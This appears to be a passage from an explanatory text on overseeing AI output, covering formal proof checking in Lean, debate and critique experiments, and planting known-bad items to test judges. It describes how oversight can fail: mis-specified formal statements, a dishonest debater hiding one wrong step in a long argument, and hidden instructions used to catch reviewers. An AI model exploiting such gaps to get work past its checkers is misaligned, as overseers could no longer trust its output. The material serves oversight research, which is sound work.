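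Consistent numbers can still come from a bad experiment. Bohannon's fake cancer paper lacked a proper comparison group, and checking its arithmetic would not have exposed that. Rerunning the analysis can also miss mistakes. The code behind the study of misleading language models cut its stories short, and running it again unchanged would have repeated the error, so somebody had to read the code to find it. Rerunning large experiments for every paper would also cost more than a conference could afford.

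Conferences make this kind of check possible without requiring it. NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload their code, ideally in a self-contained and executable form. But reviewers do not have to read the supplementary material, so a paper can go through review without anyone running its code.

### Checking a formal proof

A formal proof covers every case, which tests can't do. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs, along with a program that checks them. A small example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's mathematical library defines a number $n$ as even if there is some $r$ with $n=r+r$. The proof then goes roughly like this:

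1. Assume that $a$ and $b$ are even. By the definition, $a=r+r$ and $b=s+s$ for some numbers $r$ and $s$.
2. Offer $r+s$ as the number that makes $a+b$ even. It remains to prove that $a+b=(r+s)+(r+s)$.
3. Replace $a$ and $b$, which gives $(r+r)+(s+s)=(r+s)+(r+s)$.
4. Apply the library's theorems that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The two sides now match, and nothing remains to prove.

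At each step, Lean checks that the rule or theorem applies to exactly the expression in front of it. It would reject "this is obvious", which is the entire proof of one proposition in the first Mathgen paper. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules. This check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, so an overseer has to trust the kernel but not the AI system that wrote the proof.

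Formal proof checking can settle questions that human referees can't. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof in two proof checkers, which took until 2014.

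AI systems can now write formal proofs of major results. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version in Lean, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture concerns puzzles in which a solver gives each of many items one of $k$ colours. Each constraint links two items, and any colour for one item leaves exactly one acceptable colour for the other. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, the conjecture holds that there is a $k$ for which the following two cases are NP-hard to tell apart:

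- some colouring satisfies at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints;
- no colouring satisfies more than a share $\delta$.

Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person must confirm that the statement matches the intended conjecture. Suppose the conjecture is that a puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast program can translate every problem in a large class, called NP, into the puzzle. If someone writing the formal definition forgot the word "fast", the translating program could take as long as it needed to solve the original problem, then output one of two ready-made puzzles depending on the answer. The formal statement would be true and easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof, even though it had no bearing on the conjecture.

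Less obvious traps come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so the statement "there is a number $n$ with $1/n=0$" can be proved by taking $n=0$. Contradictory assumptions are another trap, because anything follows from them. An overseer should also check that the proof doesn't rely on extra axioms or on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can report both automatically.

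Whoever confirms the formal statement must understand its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. That still takes expertise, but far less than refereeing the proof. The larger limitation is that most AI output has no formal statement to check, since nobody knows how to express a property like the fairness of a literature review in Lean.

### Debate and critique

When no program can check an answer, a second model can still help the judge find errors. In critique, the second model lists the answer's faults. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers. Both methods assume that an error is easier to recognise once it is pointed out than to find unaided.

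Critique has worked fairly well on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise programs. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of comparisons. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Pairing it with people reduced these false reports, and the pairs caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone.

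The early results for debate were encouraging too. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser. Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

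The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. This gave the judge some evidence that didn't depend on trusting either side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used AI judges and added tasks such as mathematics and coding. Debate beat a single adviser on every type of task when the experimenters randomly assigned the adviser a right or wrong answer to argue for. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks without such a text.

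The single adviser is a weak baseline because the answer it argues for is assigned at random. It is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. Real models are not wrong half the time. If a model is right on 75% of questions and argues for the answer it believes, a judge who always agrees scores 75%. A debate that gets judges to 73% is therefore 23 points better than the random adviser but two points worse than the model arguing for what it believes. Recchia and colleagues point out that this more realistic adviser has been hard to beat reliably, in their work and in Kenton and colleagues'.

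Recent results with human judges are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people who read a debate about COVID-19 claims judged them about ten percentage points more accurately than those who heard from a single AI adviser, and the gain was larger for people who already held mainstream views. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read one round of arguments for both answers were no more accurate than the model itself. But one round is a weak form of debate, since neither side can answer the other.

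Recchia and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, the person and the AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI system and to hurt when the AI system was better, which is the case scalable oversight has to deal with.

A persuasive error can survive a debate if the judge doesn't know enough to tell a sound rebuttal from an unsound one. It can also survive if the judge knows which answer the model originally gave and leans towards it from the start. If the two debaters are copies of one model, neither may detect the error. The studies of shared errors found that using models from different companies only partly solves this.

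Long arguments are a harder problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020) after experiments with human debaters. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument with one wrong step. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step fails. A judge who has time to check five steps at random will miss the wrong one 95% of the time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate meant to prevent this. Its guarantee is theoretical and applies only to arguments that don't hinge on very small differences in probability.

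### Testing the overseer with known answers

Organisers can measure how often any oversight method fails by mixing in items with known answers. Airport security tests X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. For AI output, the planted items could be answers with a known mistake, or nonsense like the papers SCIgen generates. The judge must not be able to tell which items are planted, and the organisers must remove them before anyone uses the results.

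Suppose a judge reviews several hundred outputs, including 60 planted bad ones, and approves three of the 60. The estimated false acceptance rate is 3/60, or 5%. With only 60 planted outputs, the true rate could be quite different. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.0% to 13.9%. If the true rate were 13.9%, the judge would approve three or fewer of the 60 only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 1.0%, the judge would approve three or more only 2.5% of the time.

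This may be too imprecise to be useful. If the model produces 1,000 bad outputs a year, the judge might approve anywhere from 10 to 139 of them. Even if the judge rejected all 60 planted items, a true approval rate of up to 6% would still be plausible. Estimating a rate near 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 planted items. At 20 minutes each, they would take more than 150 hours of work and produce no usable output.

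Planting errors can also change how the judge behaves. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A judge who often sees planted errors will probably stay more alert than one who reviews a good model's output and rarely sees a mistake, so the measured miss rate would be too low. Planting fewer errors avoids this but makes the estimate even less precise.

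In 2026, ICML tested its reviewers using the hidden instructions described earlier. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on language models. This is a good way to test overseers during their ordinary work, but it measured whether they followed a rule about how to review, not how many bad papers they would have approved.

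The choice of planted items matters at least as much as their number. Suppose that 50 of the 60 items were nonsense and 10 contained a subtle error, and that all three mistakes involved subtle errors:

| Planted items | Approved | False acceptance rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nonsense texts | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 10 subtle errors | 3 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| All 60 | 3 | 5% | 1% to 14% |

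The overall figure of 5% applies only to this mixture. If nearly all of the model's real mistakes are subtle, the relevant figure is 30%, and ten items are far too few to estimate it well.

A good score on nonsense doesn't carry over to finding errors in coherent papers, because a judge can recognise a SCIgen paper just by trying to follow the argument, without checking any facts. To find a wrong number in a coherent paper, the judge has to compare it with something else, such as a table or a cited source. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study, for example, were much better at noticing misplaced answers than factual errors in confident ones. Nonsense is still worth including, because a judge who approves it probably isn't reading.

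Subtle planted errors are harder to make, and a few of those in Nguyen and colleagues' test turned out not to be errors. People also tend to plant the kinds of mistake they can think of, and a model's own mistakes may be different. Teo and colleagues' AI reviewer did much worse on the errors in withdrawn papers than on planted ones, although the two sets came from different fields. Better test items might be mistakes that the same model made and somebody discovered later, for instance when its code failed in use. These still leave out undiscovered mistakes, which may be the hardest to see.
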